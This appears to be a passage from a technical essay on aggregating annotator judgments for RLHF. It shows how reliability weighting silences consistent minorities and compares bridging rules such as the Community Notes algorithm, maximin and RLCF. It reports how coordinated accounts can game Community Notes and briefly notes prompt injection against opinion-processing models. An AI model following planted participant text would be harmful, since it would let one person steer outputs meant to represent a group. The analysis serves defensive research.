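Developers also weight annotators by reliability informally when they choose whom to hire. An annotator who fails a screening test gets a weight of zero on every later question. OpenAI's soft 75% cutoff for InstructGPT worked partly this way. It measured agreement with the researchers, whereas Dawid-Skene has to infer a standard from the annotators' answers.

Whether an applicant passes such a screen can depend on how many of its questions are political. Suppose the test has ten comparisons and an applicant disagrees with the researchers only on the political ones. The applicant scores 80% and passes if two of the comparisons are political, but scores 50% and fails if five are. A rejected applicant's views don't appear in the data, so nobody who analyzes it later can tell whether the remaining annotators agree because the question is easy or because the developer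 rejected those who disagreed.

Coyne reports that in its 2022 work, Anthropic did not select workers by agreement and banned only a few whose data were very poor. Its researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as useful for the effort as a smaller one with more checking. Banning only the worst workers removes spam and keeps most disagreement, but it also keeps more ordinary carelessness.

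### What happens to a consistent minority

Weighting annotators by estimated reliability becomes a problem when they disagree because they hold different views. Suppose the 100 annotators of the running example each judge ten comparisons. Five concern everyday requests, and everyone chooses the same answer. The other five concern politics, and all 60 members of group 1 choose one answer while all 40 members of group 2 choose the other. For simplicity, the developer estimates a single accuracy for each annotator.

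The procedure starts from majority labels, which match group 1's choices in all ten comparisons, so group 1's estimated accuracy is 1. Group 2 matches the labels only on the five everyday comparisons, so its estimated accuracy is 0.5 and its weight is log(0.5/0.5), or zero. In the next round only group 1's votes count, so the labels stay the same and the procedure stops.

A perfect record would give group 1 infinite weight. If the developer prevents this by capping estimated accuracy at 0.99, each group 1 vote gets a weight of about 4.6. Sixty such votes imply odds of more than 10^119 to 1 that group 1's answer is correct, whereas averaging would record the same comparison as a 60% preference.

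The near certainty comes mainly from treating the errors as independent, which counts 60 people who vote alike because they share a political outlook as 60 separate pieces of evidence. The high cap matters less. If the developer assumed that group 1's members were right only 60% of the time, their 60 votes would still put the odds at about 37 billion to 1.

Group 2's accuracy also depends on how many political comparisons the developer includes:

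| Split comparisons out of ten | Group 2's estimated accuracy | Weight of each group 2 vote | Effect of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | +1.39 | Counts for the chosen answer |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 8 | 0.2 | −1.39 | Counts against the chosen answer |

With eight split comparisons, the model gives the minority, group 2, the negative weights that help against adversaries. A group 2 member who prefers "Against" to "For" therefore makes the model more confident in "For". Group 2's votes on the two remaining everyday comparisons also lower the model's confidence in the answer that everyone chose, though the model still favors that answer because of group 1's votes.

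The size of the majority barely matters. A pool that divides 51–49 produces the same estimated accuracies as one that divides 60–40. If the developer replaced eleven members of group 1 with people who think like group 2, group 2 would have 51 members and group 1 would get a weight of zero instead. Starting the procedure from the minority's answers would also produce a stable result, with the two groups' weights reversed. This result fits the data less well only because it treats 60 people as guessing at random instead of 40.

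The preference versions have the same problem. In the ten comparisons, a member of group 1 and a member of group 2 agree five times and disagree five times, so their votes are almost uncorrelated. The leading eigenvector then puts nearly all the weight on the larger group and about zero on the smaller one. When the groups split on eight comparisons, the smaller group's weight is again negative. The consistency parameter is a little more flexible, because the fit can place two contested answers close together. But if the parameter can't go below zero, the best fit puts group 1's answer ahead in all five political comparisons and treats group 2's choices there as coin flips.

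Chhan and colleagues observed something similar in simulation. Eleven of their 15 users wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. The two groups' weights separated at roughly zero, with the minority's below. The weights can therefore be used to detect a minority, as the researchers propose, but a developer who used them to set labels would ignore or reverse the minority's votes. In a later test, the robot had learned to do both things well, so the groups stopped disagreeing about its movements and their weights no longer separated. A minority can therefore go unnoticed if the options being judged satisfy everyone.

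Collecting ratings instead of comparisons would not prevent the failure. In the running example, "Balanced" has the highest mean rating, 0.65, but if the developer gives group 2's ratings a weight of zero, "For" wins with 0.90. Reweighting changes the trained policy most when optimization is weak. With two answers that were equally likely at the start and a β of 1, an unweighted 60–40 split leaves the policy at 60–40, while the reweighted label moves it almost entirely to group 1's answer. At a β of 10, the policy already gives that answer 98% of the time without reweighting.

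### Telling error from dissent

Suppose another annotator joins the pool and clicks at random. This person's expected accuracy is 0.5, the same as group 2's estimated accuracy, so Dawid-Skene would tend to give both the random clicker and the members of group 2 a weight near zero. Their records would still differ. Members of group 2 get every everyday comparison right, always agree with each other, and would give the same answers if asked again. A random clicker would get about half of the everyday comparisons wrong, agree with another random clicker about half the time, and change about half of their answers if asked again.

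The simplest of these tests is to repeat a question, which can show whether an annotator's political judgments are stable or unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly over time, apparently because many had no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend also changing the wording and the order of the options, since an annotator who always picks the first answer would seem perfectly consistent if the order never changed.

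However, consistency doesn't show what an annotator means by a judgment. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can pass every repeat test, and their disagreement may disappear once the instructions define the word. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking at how different groups respond to several questions about the same quality, or asking annotators how they understood the task.

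Agreement within a group is good evidence against random clicking, but people can also share an error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators under strain, for example after long exposure to distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fifth of judgments came from strained annotators, and each was 15 percentage points more likely to favor the comforting answer as a result, an even split would become 53–47 in its favor. That would add 0.12 to the gap between the two answers' fitted scores and, with a β of 10, make the policy's odds of giving the comforting answer about 3.3 times as high.

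Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and it would add less information than hiring the same number of independent annotators. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 annotators work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same cluster. All 1,000 together provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

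These figures are hypothetical, and the paper proposes an audit without reporting one. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and little is known about strain among people who rank a model's answers. The proposed checks would still help separate a temporary state from a lasting view. A settled opinion on the minimum wage shouldn't depend on how long someone has been at work, so if preferences drift during a session, working conditions are a likely cause. The same is true if preferences shift across many annotators when their instructions change.

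Annotators can also explain their labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as a misread instruction or a problem with the interface. *EVADE* (2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset built on this idea. Annotators labeled how one sentence relates to another and explained their labels, and each explanation was then judged in a second round on whether it supported its label. Two different labels can both pass this check. On a political question, though, a reviewer from the opposing camp might reject a sincere reason as invalid, so a developer would need reviewers from both camps, or reviewers who assess only whether the reason supports the label.

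In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) combine several of these distinctions in a statistical model that separates an item's difficulty, an annotator's lasting bias, momentary noise, and the fit between a particular annotator and a particular item. The framework also includes a diagnostic for whether a task is better described by one shared truth or by a truth for each person. Developers usually start by assuming a single truth and then measure everyone against it.

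Such tests need more data than developers usually collect. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on sentence pairs with 100 judgments each, then repeated the training with fewer. About ten judgments per item were enough for most of the improvement in predicting how the labels divided, but learning which items divided people took 20 to 50. Most benchmarks have only three to five judgments per item, so a developer has to look for patterns across items.

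### What divides annotators, and what reward models learn from it

Reliability models can do harm because annotators often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. Setting aside ties and slight preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The most common cause they identified was length. Layout contributed to 20% of the divided cases in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous requests contributed to about a fifth in each. For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a database server, which could fairly mean either describing what such a server does, as one answer did, or playing the part and displaying a command prompt, as the other did.

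In MultiPref, another 20% of divided cases involved two answers that both declined or pushed back on a request, but in different ways. An annotator who consistently prefers the gentler refusal, or the shorter answer, could get a low reliability score if most of the pool prefers the opposite, so the problem is not limited to politics.

The percentages are rough. The researchers developed their categories on 100 divided comparisons from each dataset, and when three of them classified 50 more, they agreed only moderately. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* summarizes the result by saying that fewer than 25% of disagreements are pure annotation error, but the category behind that figure covers mistakes in the models' answers, not carelessness by annotators.

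Reward models favor one answer about as strongly on comparisons that divide annotators as on those that don't, so a small gap between the two answers' scores doesn't indicate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested how often the gap could be used to tell a randomly chosen divided comparison from an undivided one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%, and two large public reward models scored 49% and 40%.

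To fix this, they trained a reward model to predict a mean and a spread for each answer's rating, using data on how many annotators preferred each answer and how strongly. A wide spread means people are likely to disagree. This model raised the figure to 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual choices as accurately as the ordinary version. A variant that predicts the whole distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. The improvements are modest, but they let a developer flag some contested answers for separate treatment instead of giving less weight to the annotators who disagreed.

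Replacing the majority with an AI judge would not provide a neutral standard either. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model asked to judge MultiPref comparisons picked a winner in 74% of cases where annotators were divided and 73% of cases where they agreed. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the models differed over whether to comply, and the AI judge always preferred compliance. A developer who scored annotators by their agreement with this judge would rate those who favored refusing as unreliable.

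### Allowing several schools of thought

Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, tried to estimate reliability without assuming one right answer. They reasoned that careful workers' answers form a few large clusters, while careless workers' answers scatter. Their method groups the answers to each task and records the size of each worker's group. It then assigns each worker a reliability score and each task a clarity score, chosen so that the product of the two is as close as possible to the recorded group size. A worker who is usually in a large group gets a high reliability score, even if another group is larger.

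In the running example with five split comparisons, each member of group 1 belongs to a group of 100 on the everyday comparisons and a group of 60 on the political ones. For group 2, the sizes are 100 and 40. Solving for the scores gives group 2 a reliability of about 92% of group 1's, whereas Dawid-Skene gave it a weight of zero. With eight split comparisons, the ratio falls to 81%. The ratio can't become negative because group sizes are always positive.

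When a question has only two options, a random clicker's answer always matches some group's, and on a political question that group will be large. Tian and Zhu solve this by treating several questions as a single task. If the five political comparisons form one task, there are 32 possible patterns of answers. Each camp produces one pattern, so a random clicker has only a 1 in 16 chance of matching either camp. This is a practical way to use correlation across questions because it keeps both camps and still identifies the random clicker.

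The researchers tested the method on 402 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers identified objects in pictures, counted things and chose the most beautiful images. For a picture of 65 small human-shaped figures, all the workers' answers averaged 53.7, while the five, ten or twenty workers with the highest reliability scores gave the correct answer of 65. For a picture of 27 apples, the overall average was 22.9 and the selected workers' answer was about 26.

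Some workers answered zero for the human figures, presumably because the figures were only drawings. That is a defensible reading of the question, and the method allows for a minority to be reasonable. But it always ranked these workers below those who answered 65, and so gave them less weight, because their group was smaller.

Chhan and colleagues also simulated a crowd of 110 users who wanted one behavior and 40 who wanted another. They used the weights to sort the users into groups, then worked out labels for each group separately. About 1% of the minority's labels were wrong, and none of the majority's. With this method, reliability means how well someone represents their own group. It doesn't settle whether to train a separate reward model for each group. The two groups in this test had cleanly opposed goals, and every user judged every comparison, which is rare in RLHF data.

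### Where reliability weights remain useful

Removing spam is still justified, because someone who rates the same greeting at 10 and then at 100, or who fails simple arithmetic questions, provides little evidence about any group's opinions. Reliability weights also suit factual checks, such as whether an answer names the right president, if the developer has some labels it can trust.

*VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset for testing models on video and sound, shows how to use such labels. Annotators marked whether a given thing could be seen or heard in a clip. The researchers fixed the labels of a trusted subset in advance and used that subset to set each annotator's starting error rates. They then ran Dawid-Skene on the rest, starting with a strong assumption that their own experts were accurate. This protects against starting from a factually wrong majority, but only to the extent that the trusted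 labels are right.

A developer could use the same approach for a politically divided pool by measuring reliability only on questions with settled answers. Both groups would then score five out of five on the everyday comparisons, and the random clicker would still score lower. Annotators in the two groups would again have equal weight, so the political comparisons would return to a 60–40 split, and the developer would need another rule to decide what the model should learn from them.

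## Scoring answers by agreement across groups

Bridging is one such rule. It looks for approval from both camps, so a camp can't win just by having more members.

One reason to use bridging is that people tend to like answers that favor their own side, whether or not the answers are good, so approval from the other side is stronger evidence of quality. Suppose supporters, the people whose side an answer favors, approve of it 90% of the time if it is accurate and 80% of the time if it isn't, while opponents approve of it 50% of the time if it is accurate and 10% if it isn't. A supporter's approval then multiplies the odds that the answer is accurate by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and an opponent's multiplies them by 5, so about 14 supporters' approvals provide as much evidence as one opponent's.

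These figures are hypothetical, but *The Making of Community Notes* describes a similar pattern in the crowdsourced fact-checking program on the social network X. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, the team behind the program, write that raters who have often disagreed tend to call the same note helpful only if it is accurate.

Bridging can also help keep a shared source trusted. Baxter and colleagues argue that a correct note may do little good if readers think it unfair, and may make them trust other notes less. Stray, Yang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI models in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), drawing on research about mediators, who need the trust of both sides in a conflict. They prefer one source that everyone trusts to separate sources for opposing camps, though they accept that some models may openly take sides. For this to work, the camps only have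 to agree that an answer is acceptable, even if they disagree about the minimum wage itself.

### Polis and Community Notes

Polis, an online tool for public consultation, is an early example of bridging. According to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), Polis sorts participants into clusters by how they vote and promotes statements with high agreement across the clusters. Aviv Ovadya calls this kind of rule bridging-based ranking, and a 2023 paper by Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extends the idea to recommender systems and governance.

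Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a small pilot on what was then Twitter. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose having language models write some of the notes while people still do the rating.

At first, a note needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful. The team planned to make its code and data public, and worried that organized groups could easily manipulate a simple vote count. The team tried several alternatives and settled on a bridging algorithm. Meta now uses the same core algorithm for its own version of the program.

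Wojcik and colleagues compared the old and new rules in a survey of Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, and people who saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. Democrats rated the bridging algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

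However, the researchers used the same survey to choose among eight candidate algorithms, which probably makes the chosen one look better than it is. In a new survey in April 2022, notes chosen by the bridging algorithm reduced agreement by 26%. That survey used a lower threshold for including notes than X uses for publishing them, and it did not compare the algorithm with the 84% rule.

### The Community Notes model

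The algorithm records a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for numbers that predict the rating r that rater u gives to note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this rater compared with others.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. If they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if they have opposite signs, it lowers it.
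- i_n is the note's intercept score, the part of its ratings that the raters' viewpoints and leniency do not explain.

The algorithm estimates each person's viewpoint from their past ratings, without data on their party. Recommender systems use the same technique, called matrix factorization, to predict what someone will like. A recommender would use the whole formula to show each person different notes, but Community Notes uses only i_n, which is the same for everyone.

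The algorithm represents each viewpoint as a single number. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, report that this number typically corresponds to political orientation. They warn that with more dimensions, the algorithm might bridge differences in taste for tone or humor. In the 2022 data, a second dimension reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073.

To fit the model, the algorithm minimizes the following quantity, added up over all ratings:

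(r − predicted r)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The last two terms are penalties that keep the estimates small. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, the algorithm explains ratings by viewpoint where it can.

Suppose every rater calls a note helpful, and μ and the raters' leniency are both 0.17, about their averages on X. If half of the raters have a viewpoint of +0.5 and half have −0.5, the note's intercept score is 0.57. If all of them have a viewpoint of +0.5, the score is only 0.28, because the algorithm uses their shared viewpoint to explain more than half of the approval that μ and leniency don't account for. With a penalty of 0.15 on both intercepts and viewpoints, the one-sided note would score 0.47.

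X's basic rule is to publish a note if its intercept score is at least 0.40, so the uneven penalties keep the one-sided note from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the note's slant must be less than 0.5 in either direction. X labels a note "not helpful" if its score is below −0.05, and notes with scores in between need more ratings.

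In the same simple case, with raters evenly split between the two viewpoints, a note needs an average rating of about 0.80 from both sides to reach the threshold of 0.40. "Balanced", which both groups in the running example rate at 0.65, would fall short. A developer choosing among a model's answers could ignore the threshold and pick the answer with the highest score.

These calculations assume that the note has an average number of ratings. Selvam and colleagues explain that X applies the same total penalty to every note, however many ratings it has, so notes with few ratings get lower scores. The note that everyone in both camps calls helpful would score 0.26 instead of 0.57 if it had a tenth of the average number of ratings.

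### Rules for known groups

A developer who already knows which group each annotator belongs to can use simpler rules. One rule multiplies the two groups' approval scores for an answer, so an answer that either group rejects completely scores zero. Another, the maximin rule, takes the smaller of the two scores.

Maximum equal approval takes two steps. The developer first discards any answer if there is another that one group likes more and the other likes at least as much. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, along which raising one group's approval always lowers the other's. The developer then chooses the answer on the frontier with the most balanced approval, for example the one with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂.

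| Answer | Product | Maximin | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Balanced | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Against | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

All three rules choose "Balanced". The frontier matters if the developer adds the muddled answer from earlier, which both groups rate at 0.40. That answer also has a gap of zero, but the first step removes it because both groups prefer "Balanced".

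*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) first proposed maximum equal approval as a test of political neutrality. In that version, annotators judge whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, rather than whether it is the answer they want. An advocate of a higher minimum wage might prefer "For" and still say that "Balanced" treats the case for an increase fairly. Stray justifies the test by arguing that people with opposing views have equal dignity, even if their views don't have equal merit.

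Stray and colleagues later gave the formal definition and used it in PARETO, a dataset of Americans' ratings of AI answers to political questions. They point out that if the frontier is continuous and includes answers favoring each side, it contains exactly one point where the two groups approve equally. Maximin and the difference and ratio versions of maximum equal approval all select that point.

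But a developer always has a limited set of answers to choose from, so the rules can disagree. Suppose the choice is between "Balanced" and an answer that group 1 rates at 0.80 and group 2 at 0.60. The new answer wins under the product rule, with 0.48 to 0.42 for "Balanced", because group 1's gain outweighs group 2's loss. "Balanced" wins under both maximin and maximum equal approval.

Maximin and maximum equal approval can also select different answers. Suppose one answer has approval scores of 0.50 from group 1 and 0.55 from group 2, and another has 0.70 and 0.52. Both are on the frontier. Maximum equal approval selects the first because the gap between its scores is smaller, even though group 1's approval is 0.20 lower than for the second answer and group 2's is only 0.03 higher. Maximin selects the second because its lower score is 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the first.

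### How far group size matters

None of these three rules depends on how many people each group has, but the Community Notes model has no fixed groups, and its treatment of group size is less obvious. The running example shows how it works. For now, leave out the penalties, μ and the raters' leniency, and place group 1 at a viewpoint of +1 and group 2 at −1. For the answer "For", the model then has to satisfy two equations:

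i_n + f_n = 0.90 and i_n − f_n = 0.10

The solution is an intercept score of 0.50 and a slant of 0.40. "Balanced" has an intercept score of 0.65 and no slant, and "Against" has an intercept score of 0.50 and a slant of −0.40. Each intercept score is the average of the two groups' ratings, weighted equally by group.

Subtracting 0.2 from every annotator's viewpoint puts group 1 at +0.8 and group 2 at −1.2. If "For" keeps its slant of 0.40 and its intercept score rises to 0.58, the model still predicts 0.58 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.90 for group 1 and 0.58 − 1.2 × 0.40 = 0.10 for group 2. The intercept scores are now 0.58, 0.65 and 0.42, which are the plain averages of all 100 annotators' ratings.

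When plotted against viewpoint, each answer's predicted ratings form a straight line, and the intercept score is the line's height where viewpoint is zero. The ratings determine the line but not where zero lies relative to the two groups. If zero were at group 1's position, with group 2 at −2, each answer's intercept score would equal group 1's rating of it, and "For" would win with 0.90.

The penalties determine where zero falls on the viewpoint scale. The penalty on raters' viewpoints is smallest when the viewpoints average zero across all raters, which favors the plain averages. The penalty on intercept scores is smallest when "For" and "Against" have equal scores, since 0.50² + 0.50² is less than 0.58² + 0.42². That favors giving the groups equal influence.

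Fitting the full model to the example with the published penalties gives a compromise between the two:

| Answer | Viewpoints of +1 and −1 | Viewpoints of +0.8 and −1.2 | Full model, published penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Against | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

The scores in the last column are lower mainly because μ and the raters' leniency each account for about 0.17 of every rating. "For" leads "Against" by about 0.05. The two would be level if group size had no influence, and "For" would lead by about 0.14 if the model followed the plain averages, after the same shrinkage. So the published settings leave about a third of the larger group's advantage.

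The Community Notes model still does enough bridging to change which answer wins when one group is much larger. If group 1 had 80 members and group 2 had 20, "For" would have the higher mean rating (0.74, against 0.65 for "Balanced"), but the Community Notes model would score "Balanced" higher (0.25, against 0.20 for "For"). In a 95–5 pool, "For" would narrowly win under the Community Notes model too. A developer who wants group size to have no influence would need to change the penalties or use one of the rules for known groups.

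### Manipulation by raters

Bridging makes it harder for one side to get its way by exaggerating. Suppose some of group 1's 60 members exaggerate by rating "For" at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Ten are enough to give "For" the highest mean rating. Under the maximin rule it takes 51, because group 2's rating keeps the score of "For" at 0.10, and "For" can win only if group 1's average rating for "Balanced" falls below that.

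Pretending to belong to the other side is easier. If 23 new accounts joined group 2 and exaggerated in the same way, group 2's average would be 0.43 for "For" and 0.41 for "Balanced". "For" would then win under the maximin rule, even though none of group 2's original members had changed their minds.

Community Notes is open to a similar attack because it infers viewpoints from past ratings. Coordinated accounts can acquire different apparent viewpoints and then all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues tested the core algorithm against such attacks using X's public data up to January 2025. Of the notes with intercept scores below the median, up to 10.7% would pass the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. The figure was 7.0% when the researchers limited the attackers to the range of viewpoints their simulated accounts had reached.

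Notes near the threshold were the most vulnerable. Between 27% and 32% of notes scoring below 0.40 would pass with fewer than ten added ratings, but none scoring below −0.05 would. The researchers estimate that if X had no other safeguards, manipulating a single note would cost about $30, mostly for phone numbers to verify the accounts.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose every rater so far has a viewpoint near −0.5 and likes the note. If someone at −1 then dislikes it, the line fitted to the ratings tilts upward to the right, so it is higher at zero. The algorithm in effect predicts that people on the other side, who haven't rated the note, will like it.

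Attackers can also try to block helpful notes. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters colluded to reject helpful notes with one slant, the algorithm published none of those notes, while helpful notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. Where the other raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could block at least 90% of the targeted notes.

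Even without attackers, the simulated algorithm often failed to publish helpful notes. The simulation assumes that attackers can recognize every note that is good enough to publish, but real attackers would make mistakes.

People have tried to suppress notes in practice. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note had earned "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it, and lost that status after about a day. Other raters may have contributed to the change. The Tow Center, which investigated the case, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and a second one.

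### Defenses and reliability filters

X adds several safeguards to the core algorithm. It looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero. Selvam and colleagues point out that accounts with a range of apparent viewpoints would still meet this last requirement, but that the other two safeguards make it harder to reuse the same accounts on many notes.

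Contributors on X can normally choose which notes to rate, so the members of a coordinated group can all rate the same note. To guard against this, X now also asks a sample of contributors to rate particular notes and calculates a separate score from their ratings. If this score differs too much from the usual one, X does not publish the note. If X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts.

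Several of the researchers work on Community Notes. Their attack figures cover only the core algorithm, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against the full system.

X also filters raters by reliability. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's ratings count in the final round of scoring only if at least 66% of their eligible ratings matched the notes' eventual status. Only ratings made before the rater could have known the outcome are eligible. In the 2022 data, this test and similar ones for note writers removed roughly half of all raters and ratings.

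This filter is less harmful to a consistent minority than the reliability models discussed earlier. Dawid-Skene starts from majority labels, so it marks down group 2 for every political comparison. Community Notes evaluates raters only on notes that end up with the status "helpful" or "not helpful", and contested notes usually get neither. All three answers in the running example would get neither status, so members of group 2 would not be marked down for preferring "Against".

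The filter still depends on most raters being honest. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, it removed most of the bad raters when they made up less than about 10% of the pool. At about 12%, raters who consistently rejected helpful notes could change enough final statuses to make their ratings appear accurate. The filter then stopped removing them, and the algorithm published no helpful notes.

A reliability score can also change the ratings that honest people give. In September 2022, X began to base contributors' ability to write notes on whether their past ratings matched the notes' final statuses. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% before October 2022 to 36.2% afterward. Those who remained also moved closer to the center, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41.

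This is hard to interpret because Community Notes was expanding at the time, across the United States in October 2022 and worldwide in December. To separate out the effect of new raters, the researchers compared them with existing raters and found that the existing raters had shifted further toward the majority.

Alimohammadi and colleagues also followed 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the change. The correlation between these people's actual ratings and the ratings predicted from their viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. They see this as a sign that people were trying to match the expected outcome. It could also mean that people had begun to judge notes more on quality, which is the program's aim.

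The researchers propose weighting raters by how predictable they are once the model has accounted for their viewpoint and leniency. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the model's predictions by 0.1 would get nine times the weight of one whose ratings differ by 0.3, even if the first rater usually disagreed with the majority. On Community Notes data, this method predicted new ratings better than X's algorithm did. However, an account that consistently imitates a viewpoint would also be predictable, so the method could give extra weight to the coordinated accounts that Selvam and colleagues describe.

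## Training a model on cross-group agreement

Community Notes can score a note only after people have rated it, but during training a language model writes many thousands of answers that nobody has rated. A developer who wants to train on agreement between groups therefore needs a reward model that predicts how people on each side would judge a new answer, and a rule for combining those predictions.

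### Earlier systems

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind built at DeepMind. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and sorted them into small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on questions such as whether to renationalize the railways. A language model used these opinions to write statements that the whole group might accept. The participants then rated their agreement with each one on a seven-point scale.

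The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model. Its input is a question, one person's written opinion and a statement, and its output is a score for how strongly that person is likely to agree. They then combined the scores u₁ to uₙ of a group's n members with a formula from welfare economics:

W = ((1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1, W becomes the geometric mean, which ranks statements by the product of the scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group, and ranking statements by that score is the maximin rule applied to individuals.

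The formula therefore gives a continuous range of rules between averaging and maximin. In the version of the running example where group 1 has 80 members and group 2 has 20, "For" scores 0.74 at α = 0, 0.58 at α = 1 and 0.10 under maximin, while "Balanced" always scores 0.65. "Balanced" scores higher than "For" once α is above about two thirds.

At this stage, Bakker and colleagues had the language model write 16 statements for each set of opinions, and the system picked the one with the highest combined score. They did not use reinforcement learning. Participants preferred statements picked by average score to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. Groups began with members on both sides of about half of the questions. In 40.8% of those cases, every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's statements.

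The choice of α made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest agreement in a group. The model had read everyone's opinions before writing, so its 16 statements may have been too similar for the choice of rule to change the result. If a model writes only versions of "Balanced", averaging and bridging will pick much the same answer. The rule matters more when some of the answers please one side at the other's expense.

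DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024, added more rounds of participation. People write opinions, the system drafts statements, people criticize the drafts, and a voting procedure chooses among the complete statements. DeepMind reported that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) object that a vote can only choose among the statements the model wrote, which gives the model some control over the agenda. Their method instead builds the statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It represents each participant with a language model, scores possible texts with each of these models, and searches for the text whose lowest score is highest. By that measure it did better than the Habermas Machine, though a high score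 from a model of a person is weaker evidence than the person's own approval.

Systems that process people's opinions are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a participant writes text meant to steer the model instead of stating a view. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from a British deliberation experiment, and examined a defense that includes reinforcement learning.

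Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, looked for agreement on principles instead of on answers. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals in Polis. The votes formed two clusters, and the organizers favored principles with support in both. Anthropic then trained a model on these principles, using an AI judge to apply them. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well at language and mathematics.

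In that project, however, the public approved only the principles. Both clusters might support a principle such as "be balanced" and still disagree about whether an answer on the minimum wage is balanced. The AI judge makes that judgment during training, and the reward does not depend on whether both clusters would accept the answer.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reward each text for its own predicted approval across viewpoints. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), and designed it for models that write Community Notes. It would work roughly as follows:

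1. Collect notes that people have rated, along with the viewpoint that Community Notes has estimated for each rater.
2. Train a reward model to predict how different types of rater would rate a note.
3. When the language model writes a new note, predict the ratings of a varied panel of raters.
4. Calculate the intercept score that those ratings would give the note.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make notes with a high expected intercept score more likely.

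The proposal gives only an outline and reports no experiment, but the running example shows the effect the reward would have. Suppose the panel has equal numbers of raters at viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the reward model predicts their ratings correctly. Without penalties, the expected intercept scores are the same as before, 0.65 for "Balanced" and 0.50 for each of the other two answers. The table shows the policy that each reward produces if β is 10 and the three answers start out equally likely.

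| Reward | For | Balanced | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | 93% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Expected intercept score, evenly split panel | 15% | 69% | 15% |
| Intercept score with the published penalties, 60–40 pool | 21% | 64% | 14% |
| Maximin | 0.4% | 99% | 0.4% |

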